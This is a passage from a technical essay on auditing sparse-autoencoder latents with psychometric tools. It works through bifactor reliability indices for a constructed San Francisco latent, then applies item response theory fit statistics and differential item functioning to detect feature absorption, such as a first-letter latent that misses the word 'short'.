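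Some probes may also belong to two contexts. Oracle Park, for example, is the Giants' ballpark but is named after a technology firm. Auditors who specify the grouping in advance would normally set the Oracle Park probe's loading on the technology factor to zero, though *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?* points out that items rarely relate to only one construct. The model could then explain the probe's correlation with the technology probes only by raising the general loadings, which would make the latent look more unified than it is.

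### Alpha, the two omegas, ECV and PUC

Psychometricians summarise a bifactor model with a handful of indices. Three of them concern the total score, which here is the sum of the nine probes. Its variance is the sum of every entry in the correlation matrix: nine ones on the diagonal, 18 entries of 0.61 (nine pairs within contexts, each counted twice) and 54 entries of 0.36 (27 pairs between contexts, each counted twice). That makes

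$$\sigma_X^2 = 9 + 18\times0.61 + 54\times0.36 = 39.42.$$

The loadings divide the same total by source:

| Source | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | $(9\times0.6)^2$ | 29.16 |
| Three group factors | $3\times(3\times0.5)^2$ | 6.75 |
| Peculiar to single items | $9\times0.39$ | 3.51 |
| Total | | 39.42 |

Omega total is the share of the variance that comes from any common factor, and omega hierarchical is the share that comes from the general factor:

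$$\omega_t = \frac{(\sum a_i)^2 + \sum_c(\sum_{i\in c} b_i)^2}{\sigma_X^2} = \frac{35.91}{39.42} = 0.91,$$

$$\omega_h = \frac{(\sum a_i)^2}{\sigma_X^2} = \frac{29.16}{39.42} = 0.74.$$

Coefficient alpha is older and much more widely used, largely because it needs no factor model, only the variances of the items and of the total:

$$\alpha = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right) = \frac{9}{8}\left(1-\frac{9}{39.42}\right) = 0.87.$$

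Alpha estimates reliability, the share of variance in the total score that isn't error. It is accurate if every item has the same relation to a single trait. *Psychometric Tests* (Baker, 2026) explains that if a single trait affects the items unequally, alpha is too low, by an amount that depends on how much the loadings vary.

Explained common variance (ECV) leaves out the total score and compares the squared loadings. It is the general factor's share of all the variance that the items have in common:

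$$\text{ECV} = \frac{\sum a_i^2}{\sum a_i^2 + \sum b_i^2} = \frac{9\times0.36}{9\times0.36 + 9\times0.25} = \frac{3.24}{5.49} = 0.59.$$

The ECV of 0.59 equals the correlation between context factors from the Schmid–Leiman steps. The two match whenever the loadings are equal.

The percentage of uncontaminated correlations (PUC) is the share of item pairs whose correlation comes from the general factor alone. Of the 36 pairs, 27 join items from different contexts, so PUC is $27/36 = 0.75$. It depends only on the number of items and how the auditor groups them.

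These values are not unusual for tests of people. In a tutorial on the Personality Project website, a set of ability tests from the psychologist Louis Thurstone has an alpha of 0.89, an omega total of 0.93 and an omega hierarchical of 0.74.

### Taking the city away

An auditor can't tell from alpha alone whether the latent is a mixture, even though 0.87 would count as good for most questionnaires. Suppose the general factor is removed and everything else stays the same. Each probe still shares 0.61 of its variance with the other probes for its context, so its group loading rises to $\sqrt{0.61} = 0.781$. Probes for different contexts now have a correlation of 0. If the latent fires on all three contexts, it is a mixture of three unrelated things.

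The variance of the total falls to $9 + 18\times0.61 = 19.98$, of which 3.51 is still peculiar to single items. The indices become

$$\alpha = \frac98\left(1-\frac{9}{19.98}\right) = 0.62,\qquad \omega_t = \frac{19.98-3.51}{19.98} = 0.82,\qquad \omega_h = \frac{0}{19.98} = 0.$$

Omega total hardly changes, because it counts common variance from any source. Alpha falls further, but 0.62 would look more like a short or noisy scale than like three separate ones, and the auditor could easily raise it by adding probes. With 90 probes instead of nine, 30 for each context, the same calculation gives an alpha of 0.96 and an omega total of 0.98, even though the three contexts are unrelated. Only omega hierarchical and ECV, which are both still 0, show that the latent mixes contexts.

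People make this mistake with real questionnaires too. Revelle and Condon (2025), in *unidim*, used personality data from 2,800 people to build scales that deliberately combined two, three or all five of the Big Five traits. Alpha and omega total ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, which most researchers would find acceptable. Omega hierarchical and the paper's own index ranged from 0.30 to 0.41.

ECV has two versions. The one above uses the loadings of a bifactor model. The other, which Revelle and Condon also describe, divides the largest eigenvalue of the common part of the correlation matrix by the sum of all its eigenvalues. For the three unrelated contexts, the eigenvalue version gives 0.33 instead of 0, because each of the three equal factors accounts for a third of the common variance. For the original case, it gives 0.73 instead of 0.59. Revelle and Condon note that this version measures the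 size of the first factor, which need not be a general factor.

### More probes, higher omega

Omega hierarchical is good at distinguishing a latent that represents a city from one that fires in three unrelated contexts. It is much less useful for showing that a latent is atomic, because it describes a total score and the auditor decides what goes into that total.

Go back to the original loadings of 0.6 and 0.5, and use 90 probes. The general factor now contributes $(90\times0.6)^2 = 2{,}916$ to the variance of the total, the group factors $3\times(30\times0.5)^2 = 675$, and the single items $90\times0.39 = 35.1$. Then

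$$\omega_h = \frac{2{,}916}{3{,}626.1} = 0.80,\qquad \text{ECV} = \frac{90\times0.36}{90\times0.61} = 0.59.$$

Omega hierarchical rose, even though the latent and the contexts haven't changed, because the errors of single items average out in a long total. ECV doesn't depend on the number of probes. With ever more probes, omega hierarchical would approach $\omega_h/\omega_t = 0.81$, and only the three group factors would keep it below 1.

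The number of contexts matters even more. Reise, Scheines and colleagues (2013), in *Multidimensionality and Structural Coefficient Bias in Structural Equation Modeling*, calculated omega hierarchical for many bifactor structures, some with these same loadings. With 36 items, it is 0.79 for three groups and 0.92 for twelve. In a long total, many small group factors partly average out, as errors do. This helps someone measuring intelligence with a varied set of tests, but it should alarm an auditor, because a latent that fires in twelve kinds of context would score higher than one that fires in three, though it seems if anything more likely to be divisible.

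Omega hierarchical describes the sum of the nine probes, which is not the latent's activation and may not even resemble it. Suppose the latent follows only the three landmark probes, with equal weight. The variance of their sum is $3 + 6\times0.61 = 6.66$, of which the general factor contributes $(3\times0.6)^2 = 3.24$, or 49%. The nine-probe total would still have an omega hierarchical of 0.74, because the calculation doesn't use the latent's activation. Before applying the 0.74 to the latent, the auditor has to check at least that the latent fires in all three contexts to about the same degree.

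### Where the cut-offs come from

Reise and colleagues also proposed some widely used thresholds for treating a scale as unidimensional. They asked when a scale is close enough to unidimensional that doing so causes little bias in the estimated relation between the general factor and something outside the test, such as the relation between intelligence and job performance.

They constructed 120 correlation matrices, each from an exact bifactor model with 9 to 36 items and 3 to 12 groups. In each model, the general factor had a true effect of 0.50 on an outside variable. They then fitted a single-factor model to each matrix and recorded the estimated effect.

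One of the 120 has the same loadings as the San Francisco case, and the estimate there was 0.46. A single factor has to account for both kinds of correlation, so the correlation it fits is their average, $(9\times0.61 + 27\times0.36)/36 = 0.4225$. This implies loadings of $\sqrt{0.4225} = 0.65$, while the true general loadings are 0.60. Because the model overestimates how well the items measure the factor, it underestimates the factor's effect by the same ratio, giving $0.50\times0.60/0.65 = 0.46$.

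That is a bias of 8%. Reise and colleagues took 10% as the point where bias becomes severe, following earlier advice that 10–15% is negligible. They found that ECV and PUC together predicted the bias very well, and that omega hierarchical added almost nothing to the prediction. They tentatively suggested that the strength of the general factor matters less when PUC is above 0.80, and that when PUC is lower, researchers might look for an ECV above 0.60 and an omega hierarchical above 0.70.

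Later authors have set different thresholds. Many studies take theirs from *Evaluating bifactor models*, a review of the indices by Rodriguez, Reise and Haviland. According to *The assessment of Intolerance of uncertainty in youth*, their rule allows a scale to be regarded as unidimensional when ECV and PUC are both above 0.70, because the loadings in a one-factor model will then be close to the loadings on the general factor. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* uses minimums of 0.80 for omega hierarchical and 0.70 for ECV, and treats both as heuristics.

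Whether the San Francisco latent passes depends on the index, the threshold and the number of probes. It passes Reise and colleagues' threshold for omega hierarchical but misses their threshold for ECV by 0.01. It fails the rule that ECV and PUC should exceed 0.70, but would appear to pass if an auditor used the eigenvalue version of ECV by mistake. Its omega hierarchical is below 0.80 with nine probes and reaches 0.80 with 90.

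The larger problem is that all of these thresholds were designed for a different purpose. A psychologist who wants to relate intelligence to job performance needs to know when group factors can be safely ignored, whereas an auditor of latents is looking for those factors. In the most extreme of Reise and colleagues' cases, 36 items fall into twelve groups, with general loadings of 0.3 and group loadings of 0.6. The groups account for four-fifths of the common variance, yet the bias is only about 10% and PUC is 0.94, so the suggested rule would give little weight to the low ECV. A latent with that structure would still be a poor candidate for an atomic feature.

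Ordinary fit criteria are more useful to an auditor. The one-factor model for the San Francisco loadings has an RMSEA of 0.19 and a CFI of 0.75, both far outside the conventional limits. Reise and colleagues criticize these criteria for rejecting models whose bias is small. But a criterion that rejects a one-factor model whenever there are sizeable group factors gives a fairly good warning, even if it doesn't show how much those factors matter.

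### Newer indices

Revelle and Condon wanted an index that responds to unidimensionality and doesn't grow with the number of items. Their proposal, $u$, is the product of two measures of fit. The first, $\rho_c$, measures how well a single factor reproduces the correlations. The second, $\tau$, measures how well a single number, the average correlation $\bar r$, does:

$$\rho_c = 1-\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}(r_{ij}-\hat\lambda_i\hat\lambda_j)^2}{\sum_{i\neq j}r_{ij}^2},\qquad \tau = 1-\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}(r_{ij}-\bar r)^2}{\sum_{i\neq j}r_{ij}^2},\qquad u = \rho_c\,\tau.$$

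The $\hat\lambda$ are the loadings of the fitted factor. In the San Francisco case they are all 0.65, so both measures are based on the differences between the observed correlations and 0.4225. These differences are 0.1875 for the nine pairs within contexts and −0.0625 for the 27 pairs between them. The squared differences add up to 0.42 and the squared correlations to 6.85, so $\rho_c$ and $\tau$ are both 0.94 and $u$ is 0.88. With 90 probes $u$ is 0.87, so the number of probes barely affects it.

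For three unrelated contexts, $\tau$ is 0.25. The best single factor fits one context perfectly and the other two not at all, which gives a $\rho_c$ of 0.33. Their product, $u$, is 0.08, which is low enough to detect the mixture easily.

It works less well on the original latent. Revelle and Condon simulated 500 respondents on sixteen scales that each had a single factor, with loadings of different sizes. Values of $u$ ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, with the low ones coming from scales with very unequal loadings. A value of 0.88 falls in the middle of that range, so an auditor couldn't tell from $u$ alone whether a latent has three strong contexts or one factor that some probes measure better than others.

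The same simulations show that omega hierarchical can be low even when a scale has only one factor. Estimating it from data requires estimating group factors, and the usual procedure extracts some even if there are none. On the twelve single-factor scales with six or more items, omega hierarchical ranged from 0.11 to 0.76. The lowest value came from 24 items with high loadings, an alpha of 0.93 and a $u$ of 0.95. A six-item scale that combined two unrelated factors also scored 0.11. So a low omega hierarchical from an exploratory analysis could mean that the latent is a mixture, or that it is so uniform that there were no real groups to find. Specifying the groups in advance should reduce this problem, and so should checking $u$.

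Revelle's own documentation for *unidim* describes the index as still under development and advises caution. *Examining Multidimensional Measuring Instruments for Proximity to Unidimensional Structure* (Raykov and Bluemke, 2021) offers another recent option, which estimates how close a scale is to having one dimension and gives a confidence interval. The interval would help a psychologist with 200 respondents more than an auditor with a million texts, who is mainly unsure whether the probes are the right ones.

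### Which latents the indices would expose

The table gives the indices for the constructed cases so far, and for one more. All are computed from exact correlations, without sampling error.

| Case | Alpha | Omega total | Omega hierarchical | ECV | PUC | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor, 9 probes | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City and three contexts, 9 probes | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
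| City and three contexts, 90 probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Three unrelated contexts, 9 probes | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Three unrelated contexts, 90 probes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| One factor and one stray probe, 9 probes | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Mixtures of unrelated meanings in roughly equal parts are the easiest to detect. Omega hierarchical, ECV and $u$ drop sharply, while alpha and omega total may stay high. PUC is the same whether or not there is a general factor, so it can't be used by itself to detect a mixture.

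Levinson's latent for the two senses of "too" would be a mixture of this kind, but the Schmid–Leiman transformation needs at least three group factors. Two factors have only one correlation between them, which isn't enough to determine their two loadings on a general factor. With only two senses, the auditor would do better to fit two correlated factors and examine their correlation.

The last row is a lopsided mixture in which eight probes measure one thing, with loadings of 0.781, and the ninth measures something unrelated on which the latent also fires. Omega hierarchical is 0.90 and ECV is a perfect 1, because the stray probe is uncorrelated with the others and so adds nothing to the common variance. Only $u$ is noticeably lower, at 0.78, because $\tau$ falls when some correlations are zero. That is below the value for the city with three contexts but still within the range for single-factor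 scales. The simplest way to find a stray trigger is to look at the loadings one by one, since an index that averages over items tends to hide a rare trigger.

If the items were probes for blue and for square, the indices would drop sharply for a blue-square latent, just as they do for a mixture. But if the auditor took the items from a larger SAE and got only latents for different kinds of blue square, one factor might fit well and every index would look excellent. None of the indices would detect absorption, because their formulas don't include the latent's own activation.

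### A parent feature with children

The remaining case is the one the section began with, a general factor with strong group factors. The group factors do not prove that the latent is faulty.

Psychologists usually don't reject a test for being multidimensional. Revelle and Condon point out that the best-known intelligence tests are clearly multidimensional by design and still have one dominant factor. *Motor action observation evaluation questionnaire* reports an alpha of 0.85, an omega hierarchical of 0.55 and an ECV of 0.44 for a scale used with back-pain patients. It concludes that the scale has a general component and specific dimensions worth measuring in their own right.

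For a language model, the equivalent would be a parent feature with children. The model might represent San Francisco and also represent landmarks, technology firms and sports teams in general. Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge would then share both their city and their appeal to tourists, and the landmark factor would reflect their appeal to tourists. But that appeal is a property of the probes, which the auditor chose, and a latent that represented only the city would still produce the same nine-by-nine table. The latent could then be atomic, and the narrower "San Francisco landmark" would be the composition of the city and landmark features.

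The table would look the same if the model had no feature for the city. Articles about San Francisco mention bridges, start-ups and baseball together, so probes for these things will correlate even if the model represents each separately and the latent is a sum of the three. The general factor shows that the contexts occur together in texts, which doesn't establish that the model represents them together.

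The general factor can also disappear when there is a real parent. Suppose 1% of texts are about San Francisco, and each of the three contexts appears in these texts independently with probability one half. The presence of landmarks and of sports teams then correlates at 0.50 over all texts. If each San Francisco text instead has exactly one of the three contexts, with equal probability, the correlation is −0.003. There would be almost no general factor, and omega hierarchical would be about 0 even for a latent that fired only on San Francisco. The trees in SynthSAEBench would produce this second pattern, because at most one child of a parent fires at a time.

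The results therefore depend heavily on the length of the texts. A single token is hardly ever part of the name of both a landmark and a baseball team, so an analysis with tokens as rows would probably classify most parents as mixtures. In whole articles, the contexts can occur together, but so can things that share only a topic, which makes mixtures look like parents. Perhaps no length avoids both errors.

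Two further checks could help without a factor model. The auditor could try a context that none of the nine probes covers, such as the 1906 earthquake or the city's fog. A latent for San Francisco should fire on those texts even where they mention no landmark, firm or team, while a latent that mixes the three contexts should mostly not fire. The auditor could also add the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations and see which words become more likely. If the direction represents the city, these should include words about San Francisco in general, such as words about its fog, and not only the names of bridges, companies and teams.

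## Item response theory and the latent for words that start with S

The bifactor indices can't detect absorption, in which a latent fails to activate on some inputs where it should. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) first described the problem, using latents for the first letters of words. Item response theory, which models right-or-wrong answers, has tools for a similar problem, in which a strong pupil gets an easy question wrong.

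### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and kept the rest for testing. They ran the same activations through Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, and for each letter picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

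In one SAE, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds only to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

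Setting latent 1085 to zero made the model much less likely to answer "S", and no other latent had a comparable effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe direction from latent 1085 before zeroing it. So for this word, the model's information about the first letter did pass through the "short" latent.

To measure how often this happens, they looked at words that the probe gets right but on which none of the letter's main latents fire. They counted a word as absorbed if removing one other latent hurt the model's answer far more than removing any of the rest, and that latent's direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe gets right. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some trained on two other language models, and it was more common in wider and sparser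 SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses words whose letter is spread over several latents and words on which the main latent still fires weakly.

### Why training favours the gap

Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Ordinary S words give the activation $f_1$, and "short" gives $f_1+f_2$. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents whose directions depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

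| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 ("starts with S") | $f_1-\delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Latent 2 ("short") | $f_2$ | $f_2+\delta f_1$ |

On an ordinary S word, latent 1 has an activation of 1 and latent 2 is silent. On "short", latent 1 has an activation of $1-\delta$ and latent 2 has an activation of 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2+\delta f_1) = f_1+f_2.$$

This is exact for every $\delta$, but the activations on "short" add up to $2-\delta$. The sparsity penalty is therefore lowest at $\delta=1$, where latent 1 doesn't fire on "short". The proof lets the length of the decoder directions vary. If the length is fixed at 1, as in a standard SAE, latent 2 needs an activation of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, but the sum still falls, from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$.

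Small SAEs trained on artificial data behaved as the proof predicts. With four independent features, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. If the strength of the general feature varied a little, absorption was only partial, and the general feature's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength.

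Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a more general result, which holds at any local optimum of the standard loss if the encoder is unrestricted. For two latents, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be their activations, with a minimum of 0, and let $m_2$ be the average of $z_2$ over all inputs. At an optimum, the number

$$-\cos(d_1,d_2)$$

must lie between the lowest and highest values that $(z_2-m_2)/m_2$ takes on inputs where $z_1=0$.

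Suppose latent 1 is a parent and latent 2 is a child that fires only when the parent does. Then $z_2$ is 0 whenever $z_1$ is 0, and the only value available is −1, so the cosine must be 1 and the two latents have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate latents for "starts with S" and "short" that both fire on "short", although we would like it to. If the parent doesn't fire on "short", the child is active on some inputs where the parent is off, which widens the range of available values and allows the pair to be stable.

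Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text like the training data, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. The condition is fairly easy to satisfy, though, because it depends on the range of activations and not on how often they occur. When two directions are at right angles, the pair passes if the child fires above its average on even one input where the parent doesn't fire. The theory therefore rules out perfect nesting but doesn't predict how many S words a latent will miss.

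*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean a dictionary that keeps the parent's direction and drops the children's. If $k$ children are present at once, each with its own component of length $\alpha$, dropping them lowers the loss once the penalty per active latent reaches $\alpha^2k/(k-1)$. This result doesn't apply to first letters, because a token is only one word, so $k=1$. In that case there is no such threshold, and keeping only the parent never lowers the loss.

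### How much absorption there is

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured absorption in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using almost 169,000 tokens. In TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents, 20 to 40 of them active at a time, the absorption rate was 22–32%. The rate was at most 2.4% in TopK SAEs with 160 or more active latents and at most 7.8% in ReLU SAEs.

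A low absorption rate isn't necessarily a good sign. In the sparsest ReLU SAEs, the main latents fired on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens, but no other latent took over, so the misses didn't count as absorption. In the TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and 640 active at a time, a letter's main latent fired on at least half the tokens for an average of 8.9 different letters.

Their results also suggest that absorption can come from features that overlap, not only from a child feature nested within its parent. In one SAE, the main latent for S missed 682 test tokens. Other latents had absorbed 486 of these, and a single latent accounted for 306. That latent fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with S. Among the 7,067 absorbing latents in the study, none fired mainly within its parent's range. The definition partly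 guarantees this, because a latent counts as absorbing only if it fires where the parent doesn't. But in the SAEs with the most absorption, about half of the absorbing latents' tokens didn't start with the letter, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

One remedy is to change the training, as Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) do in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They require the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. If a general latent in the first group doesn't fire on "short" because a later latent does, the first group's reconstruction gets worse. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, found that absorption got worse with dictionary size in every design they tested, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows, however, that an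 SAE with too few latents mixes part of the child's direction into the parent's latent, and that a higher sparsity penalty doesn't fix this.

### The two-parameter logistic model

An auditor can also estimate how surprising it is that a latent doesn't fire on a token, given what other detectors do on the same token. A constructed example has eleven detectors of "starts with S": the latent under test, several latents from other SAEs, and several probes trained on separate word lists. The detectors are the items, and the tokens in a large text sample are the respondents. Each entry in the response table is 1 if the detector fires on the token and 0 if it doesn't.

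The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability that item $i$ fires on a token with trait level $\theta$:

$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}.$$

The difficulty $b_i$ is the trait level at which the item fires half the time. The discrimination $a_i$ determines how steeply the probability of firing rises around that point. The trait is whatever the detectors have in common, which here would be how strongly the language model represents that the word starts with S. This strength seems to vary, since Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the latents for B and M often miss Indonesian verbs, whose first letter the model represents only weakly.

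Plotting $P_i$ against $\theta$ gives the item's curve. With $a=2$ and $b=0$, the chance of firing is 0.018 at $\theta=-2$, 0.5 at $\theta=0$ and 0.982 at $\theta=2$. A logistic curve with positive discrimination is monotone, so it never falls as the trait level rises. To check monotonicity without assuming a logistic shape, an auditor can group tokens by how many of the other ten detectors fire and compare the latent's firing rate across groups.

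Absorption can make the curve fall at high trait levels. Suppose other latents have absorbed a fifth of the tokens at $\theta=3$ but none at $\theta=2$, perhaps because common words have both the clearest first letters and latents of their own. The firing rate is then 0.98 at $\theta=2$ and 0.80 at $\theta=3$. If the absorbed words are spread evenly over trait levels, however, the curve levels off below 1 and the check misses the absorption.

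### Outfit, infit and one silent word

Take a token with $\theta=2$ and the same item, with $a=2$ and $b=0$. The standardised residual compares the outcome $x$ with its probability:

$$r = \frac{x-P}{\sqrt{P(1-P)}}.$$

Since $P/(1-P) = e^{a(\theta-b)} = e^4$, the residual is $e^{-2}=0.14$ if the latent fires and $-e^{2}=-7.39$ if it does not. If the latent does not fire at $\theta=0$, where its predicted probability of firing is 0.5, the residual is only $-1$.

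Outfit is the average of $r^2$ over all tokens. If the model is right, the expected value is 1 at every trait level, because

$$P\cdot\frac{1-P}{P} + (1-P)\cdot\frac{P}{1-P} = 1.$$

Now suppose the sample contains 1,000 tokens with $\theta=2$, of which 50 are the word "short". The latent is always silent on "short" and follows the model on the other 950. Each silence on "short" contributes $e^4=54.6$, so

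$$\text{outfit} = \frac{50\times54.6 + 950\times1}{1{,}000} = 3.68.$$

A common rule of thumb accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, so the latent clearly fails.

Infit divides the sum of the squared raw residuals by the sum of their expected values:

$$\text{infit} = \frac{\sum(x-P)^2}{\sum P(1-P)}.$$

Infit gives less weight to tokens whose outcome is nearly certain. When all tokens have the same trait level, as here, infit equals outfit. But if the auditor adds 1,000 tokens with $\theta=0$ that follow the model, outfit falls to 2.34, while infit falls to 1.18, which is well within the acceptable range. Psychometricians often prefer infit because a few careless answers can't distort it. Outfit is better for detecting absorption, because absorption errors are failures on easy cases.

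Tokens that don't start with S dilute both statistics. With 9,000 of them at $\theta=-2$, all following the model, outfit and infit both drop to 1.27. The auditor should therefore also calculate outfit on only the tokens with high trait levels. This avoids the selection problem that comes from keeping only texts where the latent fires, as long as the trait level is estimated from the other ten detectors.

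More seriously, the figure of 3.68 assumes that the auditor already knows the discrimination and difficulty. In practice, software estimates them from the data, so the fitted curve adjusts to the S tokens on which the latent fails to fire. The latent fires on 93.3% of the S tokens and 1.8% of the others. If every token is at $\theta=2$ or $\theta=-2$, a curve with $a=1.66$ and $b=0.41$ matches both rates exactly, and outfit for the S tokens is 1.00. If trait levels varied more, a logistic curve couldn't adjust so completely, but outfit would still understate the problem.

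### Grouping the residuals by word

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that an item works differently for two groups of respondents with the same trait level. Exam boards test for it to find questions that are unfair to, say, girls or non-native speakers. They have to compare pupils of equal ability, because a lower success rate in one group could just reflect a lower average ability.

In the example, the groups are words. With the original parameters, the residuals for the 1,000 tokens at $\theta=2$ split as follows:

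| Tokens | Number | Expected firings | Actual firings | Average residual | Average squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 50 | 49.1 | 0 | −7.39 | 54.6 |
| Other S words | 950 | 932.9 | 932.9 | 0 | 1.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 982.0 | 932.9 | −0.37 | 3.68 |

If the model were right, the average residual for 50 tokens would have a standard error of $1/\sqrt{50}=0.14$, so the result for "short" is about 52 standard errors below zero. The difference remains when software estimates the parameters. With the adjusted curve that brought outfit down to 1.00, the average residual is −3.73 for "short" and +0.20 for the other words. Grouping residuals by word is therefore much more reliable than outfit for the whole item.

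The auditor can run the comparison for every word in the sample, without suspecting "short" in advance. At $\theta=2$, the chance that a sound latent fails to fire on three consecutive occurrences of a word is $0.018^3$, or about six in a million. For 5,000 words with three occurrences each, the expected number of false alarms is 0.03. The actual number would be higher, because detectors tend to repeat their errors when a word recurs.

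Tokens can also be grouped by whether a latent fires on them. For the "st" latent, an auditor could compare tokens on which it fires with tokens on which it doesn't. Repeating this comparison for every other latent in the dictionary would identify latents that might be absorbing the feature. DIF alone can't show that they are, so the last step would be to check whether removing the "short" latent changes the model's answer about the first letter, as Chanin and colleagues did.

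Partial absorption needs a further adjustment, because a latent that fires at 0.22 instead of 1 still scores 1 in a table of zeros and ones. The auditor would have to set a cut-off above zero or use a graded model with several response levels.

### Tests of the whole set of detectors

Other statistics examine pairs or sets of items, and most of them would not detect the problem with "short". Yen's $Q_3$ is the correlation between the raw residuals of two items, $x_i-P_i(\theta)$ and $x_j-P_j(\theta)$. It should be close to zero if the items are locally independent, and many researchers look more closely at pairs above 0.2. In the example, $Q_3$ is 0 for the latent under test and a working detector, because the working detector responds normally to "short". If a second detector also does not fire on "short", $Q_3$ for the latent and that detector is 0.73 over the 1,000 tokens at $\theta=2$.

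$Q_3$ can also identify the absorbing latent. Suppose the auditor adds the "short" latent as another item. Among the same 1,000 tokens, this latent fires on all 50 occurrences of "short" and no other tokens. Its $Q_3$ with the latent under test is −0.86, but would be 0 if the tested latent had no gap.

Mokken scaling, which the political scientist Rob Mokken introduced in 1971, requires monotone curves but no particular shape. Its main statistic, $H$, counts Guttman errors, cases where a harder item fires and an easier one doesn't:

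$$H = 1-\frac{\text{observed errors}}{\text{errors expected if the items were unrelated}}.$$

Values of $H$ above 0.3 indicate a usable scale, and values above 0.5 a strong one. In a sample with 1,000 S tokens at $\theta=2$ and 9,000 others at $\theta=-2$, $H$ is 0.83 for two sound detectors and 0.82 for one sound detector and the latent that misses "short". Missing "short" barely lowers $H$ because the latent fires less often and so counts as the harder item. Under Mokken scaling, a harder item should fail to fire on some tokens where an easier one fires.

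In a perfect Guttman scale, the harder item fires only if the easier one does. Under Dorrell's condition, two distinct latents in an optimal dictionary can't be related this way. Latents from one SAE are therefore unlikely to form a perfect scale even if the underlying features do, which is a reason to take the detectors from different SAEs.

William Stout's essential unidimensionality relaxes local independence. It allows small leftover covariances between items, provided that their average size approaches zero as the test gets longer. Two procedures build on this idea:

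- DIMTEST takes a small group of items that might share a second dimension, and groups respondents by their score on the remaining items. It then tests whether the suspect items still covary within those groups.
- DETECT looks for the division of items into clusters that gives the largest index. The index is the average covariance left over at fixed trait levels, counted as positive within clusters and negative between them, and multiplied by 100. Values below about 0.2 usually count as essentially unidimensional.

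If two of the eleven detectors don't fire on "short", the covariance left between them at $\theta=2$ is 0.046. They are one pair out of 55, so the DETECT index is $100\times0.046/55=0.08$, and the set passes. DIMTEST would probably find the problem if the auditor chose those two as the suspect group. But if only the latent under test has the gap, it has no second item to covary with, and both procedures should pass the set. This is reasonable for an exam, because one odd question barely changes the total score. An auditor, however, is looking for the odd item, so item fit and DIF are more useful here than tests of dimensionality.

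### Compared with existing absorption metrics

Karvonen and colleagues revised the original absorption metric to work at every layer and include partial absorption. For each token, they add up the contributions of the main latents along the probe direction, $M$, and those of other latents, $A$. If $M$ is less than the model's activation contains along that direction and other latents make up some of the difference, the score is $A/(A+M)$. The score is 1 if the main latents are inactive and 0.25 if they contribute three-quarters of the total.

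This still requires a named concept, labelled examples and a probe, though the probe may be unnecessary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues counted the tokens on which a latent specific to part of a letter fires but the main latents don't. Across TopK SAEs, this count correlated at 0.975 with the probe-based measure. The count still depends on someone choosing the concept and labelling the tokens, which may be why researchers keep returning to spelling. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the first-letter task, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds families of concepts to it. Chanin left the absorption metric out of his audit of SAE benchmarks because it diagnoses one specific failure, so its reliability is less well established than that of the metrics he tested.

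An item response analysis uses the agreement between detectors instead of a label for each token. It also distinguishes absorption from weak representation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that only 19% of the tokens that the most specific latent covering a letter missed were absorbed. For Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-", absorption explained just one of 84 misses, even among verbs that the probe classified correctly. If the other detectors also respond weakly to these verbs, the verbs' estimated trait levels will be low, and the latent's failure to fire won't be unexpected under the model.

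It is difficult to find several detectors whose errors are independent. If none of the other ten detectors fires on "short", the word will appear to have a low trait level. At $\theta=-2$, the latent's failure to fire has a residual of only −0.14. If five fire and five don't, and all have the same parameters, the best estimate is $\theta=0$ and the residual is −1. SAEs trained on the same activations with the same kind of loss could easily fail to fire on the same words, since the sparsity penalty pushes them all in the same direction.

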